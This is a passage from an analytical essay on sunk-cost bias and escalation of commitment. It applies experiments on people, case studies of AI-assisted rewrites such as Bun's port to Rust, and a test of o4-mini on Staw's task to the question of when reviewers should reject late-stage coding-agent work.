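Meyer's own experiment illustrates the problem better, perhaps unintentionally. He asked 81 project staff at a South African mining company about a project with a budget of 350 million rand and an expected return of 25%, which implies benefits of about 437 million. The forecast cost had since risen to 450 million. Meyer attributes the decision to continue largely to optimism about the benefits. He thinks managers should end a project when its total cost exceeds its benefits, even though that total includes money already spent.

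Some participants read that the project was in its third month, with 100 million rand spent and 40 million recoverable if the company stopped. Continuing would cost another 350 million plus the 40 million forgone, or 390 million in all, for benefits of 437 million. The others read that it was in its ninth month, with 285 million spent and 100 million recoverable, so continuing would cost 265 million, counted the same way. Apart from any losses caused by the delay, continuing was the better choice in both versions, even without optimistic assumptions. In the early version 31 of 37 people (84%) continued, and in the late version 34 of 44 (77%). Those who continued were more optimistic about the benefits, but being further along did not make participants more lenient.

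Heath (1995) took the criticism further in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*. An experiment can show that people continue for too long only if the next investment will clearly cost more than it brings in, and many escalation experiments leave this unclear. Heath also argued that people sometimes stop too soon, because they set a mental budget and quit when it runs out, even if spending more would be worthwhile. A company that had set aside 80 for the migration might end a sound project at handoff 8, although another 20 would bring in 150. If people do this often, late rejections need as much scrutiny as late approvals.

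A better experiment would vary past investment while keeping the future the same. Biologists have done this with mice, after a dispute over whether animals protect their young because of what they have already invested in them. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a study by Maestripieri and Alleva in which some mothers had raised four pups for eight days and others had raised eight. The researchers removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before a male intruder arrived. Mothers with eight pups defended them more fiercely than mothers with four. Mothers with four defended them just as fiercely whether they had raised four or eight.

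The nearest equivalent for people is the treasure hunt in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007). Players of a computer game decided whether to keep digging on an island or pay to move to another. The price of moving varied, so some players had paid more than others to reach their island, but that price was irrelevant to how long they should stay. The researchers expected players to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach. They varied eleven features of the game to see what strengthened this tendency, including whether players saw an island's value on arrival or had to discover it by digging. The effect was "surprisingly small", and the proposed psychological causes generally made little difference to it.

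This is evidence that people can ignore a sunk cost when the game makes the next choice fairly clear. A reviewer at handoff 8 has a harder job, because they aren't shown the value of p and have to estimate both it and the rework.

### When past spending is evidence

The argument so far has treated past spending as irrelevant. Some economists go further and argue that a sensible person should often consider it, because it carries information about the future.

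The standard example is waiting for a bus. Northcraft and Wolf pointed out that someone who has waited twenty minutes may be right to keep waiting, since the bus is now more likely to come soon. Arkes and Blumer agreed that such a case is not a pure demonstration of the sunk-cost effect, but replied that the argument doesn't apply to their theatre audience, who weren't waiting for anything.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2007), quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, argue that past investment is uninformative only in the rather special case where the chance of success on the next attempt stays the same however many attempts have failed. They think greater investment usually means that success is closer, but it can also mean that success is further away.

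Suppose an agent has tried several times to fix the copying scripts. If there are ten possible causes and each attempt rules one out, the chance of success on the next attempt rises from 10% at the start to 50% after eight failures. Now suppose instead that the approach starts out equally likely to be sound or hopeless, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of working if the approach is sound. The chance of success then falls from 25% on the first attempt to about 17% on the second and 10% on the third. Repeated failure is therefore a reason to persist in the first case and to roll back in the second.

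Oil exploration resembles the second case. A dry well costs money, but it is also evidence that the field is poor. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) found that the more dry wells a company had drilled, the less willing geologists were to pay for another, which is the opposite of the usual sunk-cost effect.

McAfee and colleagues add that stopping can destroy a valuable option. American regulators in the 1970s and 1980s accused electricity companies of pouring money into uneconomic nuclear plants. Closing a reactor means dismantling or entombing it, and restarting is extremely expensive. Because energy prices vary so much, keeping a plant that was losing money may have been sensible. This defence is weaker for software, because version control preserves the unfinished work, so a company can resume it later at little cost.

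Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, simulated how organisations repeatedly commit resources to the same project. The simulation produced spending beyond the point where benefits equal costs, the usual sign of escalation, without any decision error. So even a real overspend does not prove that somebody reasoned badly.

### A sunk cost in place of a forgotten forecast

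The most developed theory of this kind starts from the fact that people forget why they began a project. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2009) models an investor who estimates that a project will be worth X, learns that starting it costs c₁, and decides whether to begin. Later the investor learns that finishing will cost c₂ and decides whether to continue. An investor who remembers X should finish whenever c₂ is no greater than X, regardless of c₁.

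Now suppose the investor has forgotten X but remembers c₁. The investor would have paid a high starting cost only for a project with good prospects, so a high c₁ suggests that X was high. The investor should finish if c₂ is no greater than the average value of the projects that were worth starting at c₁. This average rises with c₁, so the investor is more likely to finish a project that cost more to start. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after its commercial prospects had faded.

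In the theory, a high c₁ can also favour stopping. If projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to run, a high c₁ suggests lower future profits. This effect can be stronger or weaker than the one that favours continuing.

To test the theory, Baliga and Ely recruited 100 MBA students and gave each of them 20 projects. A project was worth 7 or 12 points, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish. The students made all their starting decisions before any of their finishing decisions, which made it hard to remember each project's value. When they decided whether to finish a project, the screen showed its starting cost and two possible values, without marking the true one. If both values were 12, the students didn't need to remember the project's value.

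Suppose the student's project costs 10 to finish and might be worth either 7 or 12. If the student paid 6 to start it, it must be worth 12, because a project worth 7 could at best have broken even, so the student should finish. If the student paid only 1 to start it, it could be worth either amount, and the average of 9.5 doesn't justify spending 10.

| Projects that cost 10 to finish | Finished, after paying 1 to start | Finished, after paying 6 to start |
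|---|---|---|
| Value known to be 12 | 118 of 131 (90%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Value could be 7 or 12 | 71 of 210 (34%) | 40 of 94 (43%) |

When the students knew the value, a high sunk cost made them much less likely to finish, although finishing was always right. When they had to rely on memory, the pattern reversed. The 9-point rise in the second row could be due to chance, but the 41-point swing between the rows almost certainly isn't, and the case for the theory rests on that swing. But most students who had paid 6 didn't draw the inference and abandoned a project worth finishing. Forgetting seems to make people more likely to honour sunk costs, though few of them can have been reasoning exactly as the theory describes.

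Reviewers of agent work are in a similar position if they receive the code without the reasons for it. At handoff 8, a reviewer who can't find out why the company chose a custom migration may reasonably infer from the seven or eight completed stages that somebody expected a lot from it. The inference is weaker if the stages were cheap, since a company will often spend $500 on something it doesn't expect much from. The inference should also disappear once the reviewer has the original forecast, so any leniency that remains needs another explanation.

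The same reasoning complicates any comparison of real projects. Baliga and Ely point out that an observer who can't measure a project's expected value will see people finishing expensive projects more often, and may mistake this for bias. They suspect something similar happened in Arkes and Blumer's theatre study, where someone who got a discounted ticket could have told a less enthusiastic friend, who then queued in hope of the same discount and later attended fewer plays. In a company's records, projects at handoff 8 have passed a review at handoff 4, so they should be better on average than projects at handoff 4 and win approval more often, even if the work already done doesn't influence any reviewer.

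### Leaving out the harm

The 30% threshold depends heavily on the $50,000 cost of a flawed system. A reviewer who thinks only about the company's schedule might regard a flawed system as worthless but not harmful, while one who considers the customers might put the harm much higher.

| Harm if the flawed system goes live | Threshold at handoff 4 | Threshold at handoff 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 40% |
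| 50 | 10% | 30% |
| 450 | 3% | 10% |
| 2,850 | 0.7% | 2% |

The late threshold is always three times the early one, because the rework is three times as large. But as the harm from a serious flaw grows, both thresholds become so low that the gap between them justifies very few approvals. If the harm is 2,850, a reviewer at handoff 8 who approves work with a 10% chance of a serious flaw is badly wrong, however much rework a rollback would require. The argument for late approval is strongest when mistakes do little harm, but people usually most want a checkpoint on projects where mistakes would do a lot of harm.

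The people harmed may also not be the ones who pay for the rework. The company pays for six stages of rework immediately, while the customers who lose their credit balances may never find out. A reviewer who enters only the costs in the project's accounts can follow the formula and still reach the wrong answer.

### Who estimates the probability

A correct threshold does not protect against a bad approval if the person estimating p wants to finish. At handoff 8, a person who believes the chance of a flaw is 35% has to lower that estimate by only six points to justify approval. In the aeroplane experiment, students with a sunk cost were more optimistic than those without one by about the same amount.

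McNamara and colleagues (2002), quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, studied a bank that tried to control escalation among its loan officers. When an officer downgraded a borrower, the bank either monitored the loan more closely or gave it to someone else. These interventions reduced escalation, but the threat of them made officers more likely to keep rating risky borrowers as safe, and lending to those borrowers then grew by more than 30% on average. A rule that requires a rollback whenever p exceeds 30% would create the same temptation to write down 25%.

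This considerably weakens the defence of late approvals. A reviewer swayed by accumulated work can still follow the rule, sincerely reporting a low probability and applying the correct threshold to it. Anyone who checks the decision against the reviewer's own figures will find nothing wrong.

### A further check

The calculation also assumed that the reviewer must either approve or roll back at once. Suppose an engineer could determine for certain whether the scripts drop any credit balances by comparing the old and new systems, at a cost of 2 ($2,000). The company would then roll back only if the flaw were real. At handoff 8, the expected return from checking first is 130(1 − p) + 70p − 2, or 128 − 60p.

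If p is 20%, well below the threshold, approving returns 90, rolling back returns 70, and checking returns 116. With this check available, immediate approval is best only if p is below about 1.4%, and immediate rollback only if p is above about 97%. Real checks are less reliable than this one, but the range where checking is best is so wide that even a fairly poor check would often be worth running.

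A check is also worth more at the late review, because trying to avoid either mistake by guesswork risks a larger loss. When the reviewer is exactly at the threshold, a perfect check is worth up to 42 at handoff 8, compared with 18 at handoff 4. The large amount of rework may justify refusing to roll back on a suspicion, but it makes failing to investigate that suspicion harder to justify.

The rehearsal in stage 9 could serve as the check if it could reveal the flaw. The company would spend 10 on the rehearsal, learn whether the flaw was there, and if necessary redo stages 3 to 10 for another 80. Approving at handoff 8 would then be right at any probability of a flaw up to about 86%. But that figure holds only if somebody can stop the project after the rehearsal, and the company has planned no review at handoff 9.

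## The case that agent work is too cheap to protect

Both positions so far assume that a late rejection destroys something worth keeping. Some people who work with coding agents doubt this. Commenting on one fast rewrite, Mitchell Hashimoto, a software engineer quoted in Willison (2026), said the software's owners could now move it to almost any programming language "in roughly a week or two". He added that once the language they had just chosen stops being useful, "it can be thrown out".

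If a company can treat a whole programming language this way, a few stages of a billing migration shouldn't be hard to give up. Agents could rebuild in hours what took people months, and the reviewer at handoff 8 wrote none of the code, so discarding it should feel like little loss. On this view, the reviewer has no reason, good or bad, to protect the accumulated work, and the late review should be nearly as strict as the early one.

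### What cheap rework does to the threshold

In the migration with the suspect copying scripts, redoing stages 3 to 8 cost $60,000, so approval at handoff 8 was justified up to a 30% chance of a flaw. If agents cut the price of every stage to a tenth, the rework costs $6,000 and that threshold falls to 3%. The threshold at handoff 4 falls from 10% to 1%. The late threshold is still three times the early one, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.

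Lower prices also turn some good decisions into bad ones. At the old prices, approving at handoff 8 despite a 20% chance of a flaw was worth $20,000 more on average than rolling back. At the new prices, approving returns $108,000 on average and rolling back returns $142,000, so approving is $34,000 worse. Of the 500 suspected flaws in the earlier example, with probabilities from 5% to 45%, a forward-looking reviewer would now approve none at either review. Any approval would therefore be a mistake, which would make bias much easier to spot.

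When rework is this cheap, doubt about whether it will fix the flaw can matter more than its cost. A 5% chance of the same flaw in the redone work would raise the threshold at handoff 8 from 3% to 8%. Such doubt is reasonable when the same agents start again from the same instructions.

### Code that users discard every day

People already throw away a lot of agents' code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on more than 700 public projects. The developers had chosen to install a tool that logs each session and records whether a person or an agent wrote each line they committed (saved to the project's history). Users committed 59.4% of the code the agents produced and deleted about 30%. The agents overwrote most of the rest, typically after a user objected to the first version.

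The discarded code cost little. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 committed lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines cost about $271, which few companies would hesitate to write off.

This evidence is directly about agent code, but it applies to checkpoints only by analogy. A user in a session deletes code soon after asking for it, before anyone has built on it, and can drop one part and keep the rest. Deleting it also brings the user closer to a finished commit, whereas a rollback at handoff 8 moves the project further from completion and has to be explained to other people. The code a late reviewer sees has also already survived this kind of deletion, so a company could discard 40% of the drafts within every stage and still never roll back a stage it had accepted.

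The same data give some reason to doubt that people discard code more readily when they didn't write it. In sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents' code may have been better in those sessions, or that the users may have looked at it less carefully. The developers were also early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so others may behave differently.

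### Two large rewrites

Two rewrites from 2026 suggest what a late rejection would cost on a big project. Anthropic bought Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. It took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

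According to heise's *AI Porting*, a German news report, Sumner wrote on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He merged it on 14 May. By his own account, his opinion went from "this is worth trying" to "I'm going to merge this" once a large share of Bun's tests began to pass. The completion effect could explain this, but passing tests are also good evidence that the code is sound. Because progress and evidence of quality rose together, we can't tell from this case which one changed his mind.

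If Sumner had rejected the port on 13 May, Anthropic would have lost the computing and most of two weeks, but the Zig version still worked and its users would have noticed nothing. A second attempt would probably have cost less than the first, because Sumner would still have had the translation guide and the corrected instructions to the agents. When the agents began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, for example, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand, and the problem stopped within hours.

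Still, $165,000 is a lot of money to discard. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* compares it to one engineer's yearly base salary at a mid-tier American company. Three such engineers would cost $495,000 a year, so the agents cut the time more than thirtyfold but the cost only about threefold. At handoff 8, a threefold fall in cost would lower the billing reviewer's threshold to 10%, not 3%.

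Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, argues that the bill also doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. People took much longer to trust the translation than the agents took to produce it. Lockwood found on 27 July that Bun had still not released a new version, and that open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Sumner himself distinguishes merging the port from releasing it, and reports 19 errors that the port introduced and his team later fixed.

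GitHub's rewrite would have been harder to reject as a whole. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes replacing the software that runs the company's coding agents with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about $120,000 of AI and three weeks of Toub's time, and that he thinks the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If the team had five people on the salary above, the cost fell roughly six- to thirteenfold. This estimate leaves out the colleagues who reviewed the work (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

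Toub's team replaced the live product's components one at a time, through 128 pull requests (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*), and shipped 135 releases during the work. An average pull request used less than $1,000 of AI, so rejecting the last one would have cost very little. Rejecting the whole rewrite at that point would have meant restoring the old components in a product that customers were using and the rest of the team had kept extending. Unlike Sumner, GitHub never had to make one large decision at the end, but by then it had no intact old version to return to.

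Neither project ended in a rejection, so neither is evidence that people find it easy to reject work that took little effort. Sumner and Toub also work for companies that sell coding agents, and companies have less reason to publish abandoned rewrites than completed ones.

### What a rejection still destroys

Both teams could check the new code against a working original. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks. The Pragmatic Engineer lists such a suite among the conditions for repeating Sumner's result, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Without these, other costs matter more. An essay on tianpan.co (2026) argues that companies can now afford to retype a system, and should instead ask how much undocumented behaviour it has and how cheaply they can check that the new version matches.

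Osmani (2026) similarly argues in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that, with old systems, much of what a team knows and much of what other teams expect from its software is not in the code. In the billing migration, an agent working on the invoicing rules in stage 5 might ask how to bill a customer who cancels mid-month. If somebody in finance answers in a chat message and nobody records the answer elsewhere, the next agent after a rollback has to ask again or guess.

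Delays can cost more than any of this. If the company can switch systems only between billing periods, a rollback that takes the agents four days may delay the switch by a month, and the company has to pay to run the old system for that month. The invented figures below, in thousands of dollars, include such costs along with the agents' work, which is priced at a tenth of what it used to cost.

| Cost of rolling back to the end of stage 2 | At handoff 4 | At handoff 8 |
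|---|---|---|
| Agents redo the finished stages | 2 | 6 |
| People repeat their reviews | 1 | 2 |
| Finance staff settle the unrecorded questions again | 0 | 2 |
| The old system runs for another month | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 20 |
| Approval threshold | 1.5% | 10% |

The agents account for less than a third of the late total. Even if they were free, the threshold at handoff 8 would be 7%. Cheaper agents make both reviews stricter in this example, but they also make lateness matter more, because the human costs fall mostly on the late review. With free agents, the late threshold would be almost seven times the early one, instead of three times.

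Once later stages are built on a flawed one, undoing it can also create work outside the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, before Bun had formally released it. After that, abandoning the port would have meant changing Claude Code too. Similarly, if another team starts using the new customer pages before the billing migration is complete, a rollback will disrupt that team's work.

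All of these are future costs. The human effort has already been spent, and it is large even when the code is cheap. Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude before any translation began, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. A rejection would have left the written rules usable, unless they were what had gone wrong, but it would have made the days of monitoring look wasted. Reluctance to waste that effort could therefore still sway whoever supervised the agents, even if the computing bill was trivial.

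### Whether late flaws cost more to fix

A reviewer might also approve a flaw at handoff 8 because of the common belief that problems become far more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. This is plausible, since one wrong sentence in the requirements can affect hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and related works, which drew on large systems of the 1970s. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have since reported, without publishing the data, that fixes on large projects cost more than 100 times as much after delivery as early on. But at NASA's Johnson centre, some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

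Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. They suggest that better languages and tools have made late changes easier than they were in the days of punch cards.

Their definition of a delayed-issue effect was strict: fixing an issue in one phase had to take more effort than in all earlier phases combined. If a fix took two hours in the first phase and three in the second, it would have to take more than five in the third. A smaller rise could still matter to a reviewer. All 171 projects also followed the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes. The researchers disclose this and argue that the method mainly records work rather than changing it. A result about problems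 in general also may not hold for the rare problem that everything else depends on, like a data model with a single currency.

Even so, the study weakens a common excuse for late approval. It concerns the effort of fixing a problem, not the cost of discarding the stages built after it, and a reviewer who can order a cheap repair doesn't have to choose between approval and a rollback. If a patch to the copying scripts cost $4,000 at either review and reliably removed the flaw, approving the work without the patch would be right only if the chance of a flaw were below 2%, at both handoff 4 and handoff 8.

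Agents may widen the range of flaws that a team can repair this way. Before the Bun translation, Sumner had tried to divide the program into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but some of the parts depended on each other in circles. "Instead of starting over", he had agents work out where the misplaced code belonged and move it. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents cleared in roughly 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. The agents knew what was left to fix because the compiler listed the errors, but there would be no such list of the customers whose credit balances the copying scripts had dropped unless somebody thought to compare the two systems.

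## Whether the pressure reaches a reviewer who did not start the project

In the main version of the aeroplane experiment, students imagined that they had put the first $10 million into the plane themselves, but the reviewer at handoff 8 may have had no part in choosing the billing migration. If reviewers are lenient because they want to justify their own earlier decision, a company can get a strict late review by assigning a different reviewer. Changing the reviewer will help less if they are lenient because they already think well of the project, or because it is nearly finished. The person who asks a coding agent for work is often the only one who reviews it, so the reason for the leniency matters in many reviews.

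The evidence on people again applies only by analogy, since it comes from decisions about products and loans. Some evidence comes directly from AI models making decisions, but none of it involves reviewing an agent's work.

### An investment that somebody else chose

The idea that responsibility drives escalation comes from an experiment in Staw's 1976 paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played a financial executive at a company with falling income. The company was about to put $10 million into one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote a short justification. Others read that another executive had already chosen.

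All the students then saw the two divisions' results for the next five years. Some saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse. The students then had another $20 million to divide between the divisions as they liked.

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the chosen division got about $9 million. Investment rose only when students were responsible for the choice and the result was bad.

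Staw attributed escalation to self-justification. When a decision fails, the people who made it feel that their competence is in question, and they can defend it by investing more in the hope that the decision will turn out well. People who inherit the failure don't have to defend their competence in this way. This predicts that a reviewer who joined the migration late will be no more lenient at handoff 8 than at handoff 4, apart from any effect of differences in rework.

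Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, gave Staw's task to Polish speakers and analysed 365 responses, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever division had done better, regardless of who had chosen it. However, Białek and colleagues left out the written justification, because writing one might also help people remember the case. If self-justification causes the effect, writing the justification may have helped to produce it in Staw's study.

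*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another attempt, which it classes as mixed. A weak responsibility effect could mean either that newcomers are as lenient as the people who started the project or that neither group is very lenient. The Polish results fit the second reading, because even people who had made the first choice moved their money when it went badly.

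Other studies suggest that responsibility adds to escalation but isn't required for it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reached that conclusion from a sample of 257 undergraduates. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested in a working organisation whether separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones helps, and found only conditional support.

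### How an earlier good opinion survives bad news

People can think well of a project they did not start. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) designed an experiment to separate the effect of a good opinion from the effect of having made the first decision. Their 142 participants were MBA students and middle managers on an executive MBA course, all with some teaching in decision-making.

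The participants read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for truck emissions. An analyst's report predicted the product's market share, the growth of the market and the main competitor's response. It also estimated how much each would matter to the product's success (70%, 8% and 22%). The predictions were favourable enough that nearly everyone favoured a launch.

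In the high-involvement condition, participants made the launch decision. They read that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched became the product's brand manager. In the low-involvement condition, the boss made the decision, and participants only gave anonymous estimates of the product's prospects. They then worked on a different project for two years before the company asked them to help re-examine the launch.

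All participants then learned that market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that the company couldn't correct. They also learned that the market had grown faster than expected, and they received no new information about the competitor. They could continue, or withdraw the product and sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum. The analyst's revised forecast put the expected return from continuing well below that sum, so the experiment avoids the objection that continuing may have been the right choice. In an earlier study with similar materials, all 20 academic experts who saw the figures chose to stop.

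Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 participants who had rejected the launch or whose estimates implied that they would have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) continued. Participants who had made the launch decision themselves were more likely to continue, but involvement had no statistically significant effect once the analysis controlled for their current beliefs about the product. Involvement also did not change how participants revised their beliefs. The researchers concluded that the main cause was belief inertia, which distorted participants' thinking in three ways.

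Participants' original opinion of the product distorted how they read later facts about it. Their new ratings of market share depended partly on how promising they had first found the product as a whole, when they should have depended only on their old ratings of market share and the latest figures. The same was true of market growth. Ratings of the competitor's response showed no such effect, presumably because there was no news about it to misread.

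Participants also came to treat whatever had gone badly as less important. Both before and after the news, they divided 100 points among the three factors to show how much each mattered. For each point that a factor's rating fell on a nine-point scale, they took away roughly two of its importance points, even though nothing in the news suggested that market share had become less important.

Finally, participants counted their first opinion twice. A person can soundly reach a new overall verdict either by adjusting the old one in light of the news or by building a new one from their updated view of the facts, which already reflects their old opinion. Participants mixed the two methods, so their old opinion influenced the verdict both directly and through their view of the facts.

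Suppose a trial run at handoff 8 shows wrong credit balances in a few copied accounts. A reviewer who liked the project at handoff 4 might blame untidy test data, decide that a few balances matter less than the switch-over date, and then also count the project's good progress so far in its favor. The reviewer could do this without having chosen the migration or caring about the money spent.

A reviewer should give some weight to an earlier favorable opinion. Suppose the reviewer had good grounds at handoff 4 to estimate a 10% chance of a serious flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. Wrong balances are six times as likely to appear if the copying scripts are flawed as if they are sound. If wrong balances then appear, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of a flaw. In the version of the migration where the approval threshold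 at handoff 8 was 30%, the reviewer should roll back because 40% exceeds that threshold.

A reviewer who plays down the trial run, treating wrong balances as only three times as likely if there is a flaw, puts the chance of a flaw at 25% and approves. A reviewer who reads the trial run correctly but counts the original 10% twice puts that chance at about 7%.

A newcomer who doesn't know why the earlier reviewer was confident might start from 25% and reach 67%, which leads to the right decision here. But if wrong balances were only twice as likely with a flaw as without one, the informed reviewer would correctly get 18% and approve, while the newcomer would get 40% and order six stages of unnecessary rework. A reviewer with no earlier opinion is protected from belief inertia but lacks what the earlier reviewer had learned.

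The experiment is less conclusive about involvement than Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest. Having made the first decision multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before they accounted for people's beliefs, and by about 2.2 afterwards. The second estimate was more uncertain, so it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). With about 126 people in the analysis, the experiment can't rule out that involvement doubles the odds of continuing, apart from its effect on beliefs.

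Some of the double counting may also be an artifact of the questionnaire. Ratings of three factors can't capture everything a person knows about a product, and their earlier overall opinion may legitimately reflect some of what the ratings miss.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They point out that people who choose a course of action usually prefer it, whereas some of those assigned one would have chosen differently. In two experiments, people who had no responsibility for the choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers accounted for preference.

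This may explain Staw's result without appealing to self-justification. Some of the students who inherited a failing division would have picked the other division themselves, and they had no reason to stay loyal to their predecessor's choice. If so, a new reviewer who thinks the migration was a good idea could be as lenient as the manager who ordered it.

A complete file may not do much to correct a reviewer's bias if people already seek out unfavourable evidence but go wrong when they interpret it, as the valve experiment suggests. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in the information that people looked for after bad news about their own decision.

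### When somebody new takes over a bad loan

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) provide some evidence from real decisions. They followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans after turnover among their senior managers. Self-justification theory predicts this, because a loan officer or executive who inherits a bad loan can admit the loss without admitting a mistake.

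But new executives also have a selfish reason to declare losses quickly. Early on they can blame their predecessors, and clearing out the bad loans makes later results look better. The write-offs may therefore reflect a change of incentives more than a clearer view of the loans. A newcomer at handoff 8 has a similar reason to be strict if they will have to run the billing system after the switch-over, but not if they return to another department the next day.

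Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that at the bank McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied, giving a troubled loan to a different officer weakened escalation but did not eliminate it. A loan changed hands only after a downgrade, and officers had learned to avoid downgrades, so the new officer saw only loans that somebody had already admitted were in trouble. If a company brought in a new reviewer only after the existing one reported a serious concern, it would give the existing reviewer a reason not to report serious concerns.

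We can't learn much about the completion effect from either bank study. A loan has a repayment date, but a bank officer isn't working on something that will soon be finished, as the reviewer of a migration is.

### Three possible reviewers at handoff 8

The company could give the review at handoff 8 to the manager who commissioned the migration, the engineer who approved it at handoff 4, or a newcomer who reads only the project's file. Different pressures could influence each of them.

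| Source of leniency | Manager who commissioned it | Engineer who approved handoff 4 | Newcomer with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to justify an earlier decision | Yes | Yes, if the flaw was already there at handoff 4 | No |
| Earlier good opinion | Very likely | Likely | Only if the file creates one |
| Reluctance to waste past work | Yes | Yes | Probably, but less |
| Nearness to the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

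Under any of these explanations, we should expect the manager to be the most lenient reviewer. Consistent with this, Lee, Keil and colleagues found that people escalate more on failing goals they set themselves. The manager also has the most to lose if the project ends, whereas nobody in these experiments risked a real job.

The two explanations make different predictions about the engineer. Suppose a review at handoff 8 could find a flaw in either stage 3 or stage 7. Rejecting the work because of stage 3 means admitting that the review at handoff 4 missed something, so self-justification predicts leniency about that flaw. It gives no reason for leniency about stage 7, because the engineer has no earlier approval of that stage to defend. Belief inertia predicts leniency about both flaws, because the engineer's good opinion is of the whole project.

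The valve experiment and the work on preferences both suggest that the engineer will be somewhat lenient about either flaw. To confirm this, a company would need to compare the engineer with a newcomer who reviewed the same flaws. Counting the engineer's approvals wouldn't be enough, because the older flaw also requires more rework and warrants a higher threshold.

A reviewer who is new to the project is the most likely to review it strictly, but the experiments haven't tested this kind of reviewer very well. Biyalogorsky and colleagues acknowledge that even the low-involvement participants in the valve experiment had studied the product and estimated its chances before the launch. Those participants are more like the engineer than like someone who arrives at handoff 8. The researchers recommend giving the decision to a person with no earlier beliefs about the project. This is a sensible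 inference from their results, but their study didn't include such a person.

Some evidence suggests that other people's spending can sway a newcomer too. The students Arkes and Blumer tested were much more willing to finish another firm's plane than to start it. Białek and colleagues cite research by Olivola (2018) on an "interpersonal" sunk-cost effect, in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had spent time, effort and money on it. Neither result depends on the person having made the first decision.

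The project file can also give a newcomer a good opinion of the project, and people who want the project to continue will usually have written most of it. In the valve experiment, participants read only a short written case and an analyst's forecast, and the view they formed later distorted their reading of bad news. If the migration's file opens with the original business case and a list of seven stages that passed their tests, and doesn't mention the wrong balances until page 12, the newcomer may already have a favourable view when they read about the balances.

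### AI models as reviewers

A company might instead give the review to another AI model. A model has no salary or career at stake, and a new session has no memory of approving stage 4. But developers train models on human writing, which includes many examples of people defending failing projects, so models might have learned to do the same.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded. Their first study repeated Staw's task 2,000 times. In half the trials the model made the initial choice of division itself, and in the other half it inherited a predecessor's choice. The table shows how much of the $20 million it then gave that division on average.

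| Who chose the division | It then did badly | It then recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model allocated money according to the divisions' results, whoever had made the earlier choice. It gave a failed division slightly less when it had chosen that division itself, which is the opposite of Staw's finding. In the 500 trials where its own choice had failed, it never gave that division more than $8 million. The model had earlier judged the same division to be the better prospect, so these allocations also show no obvious belief inertia.

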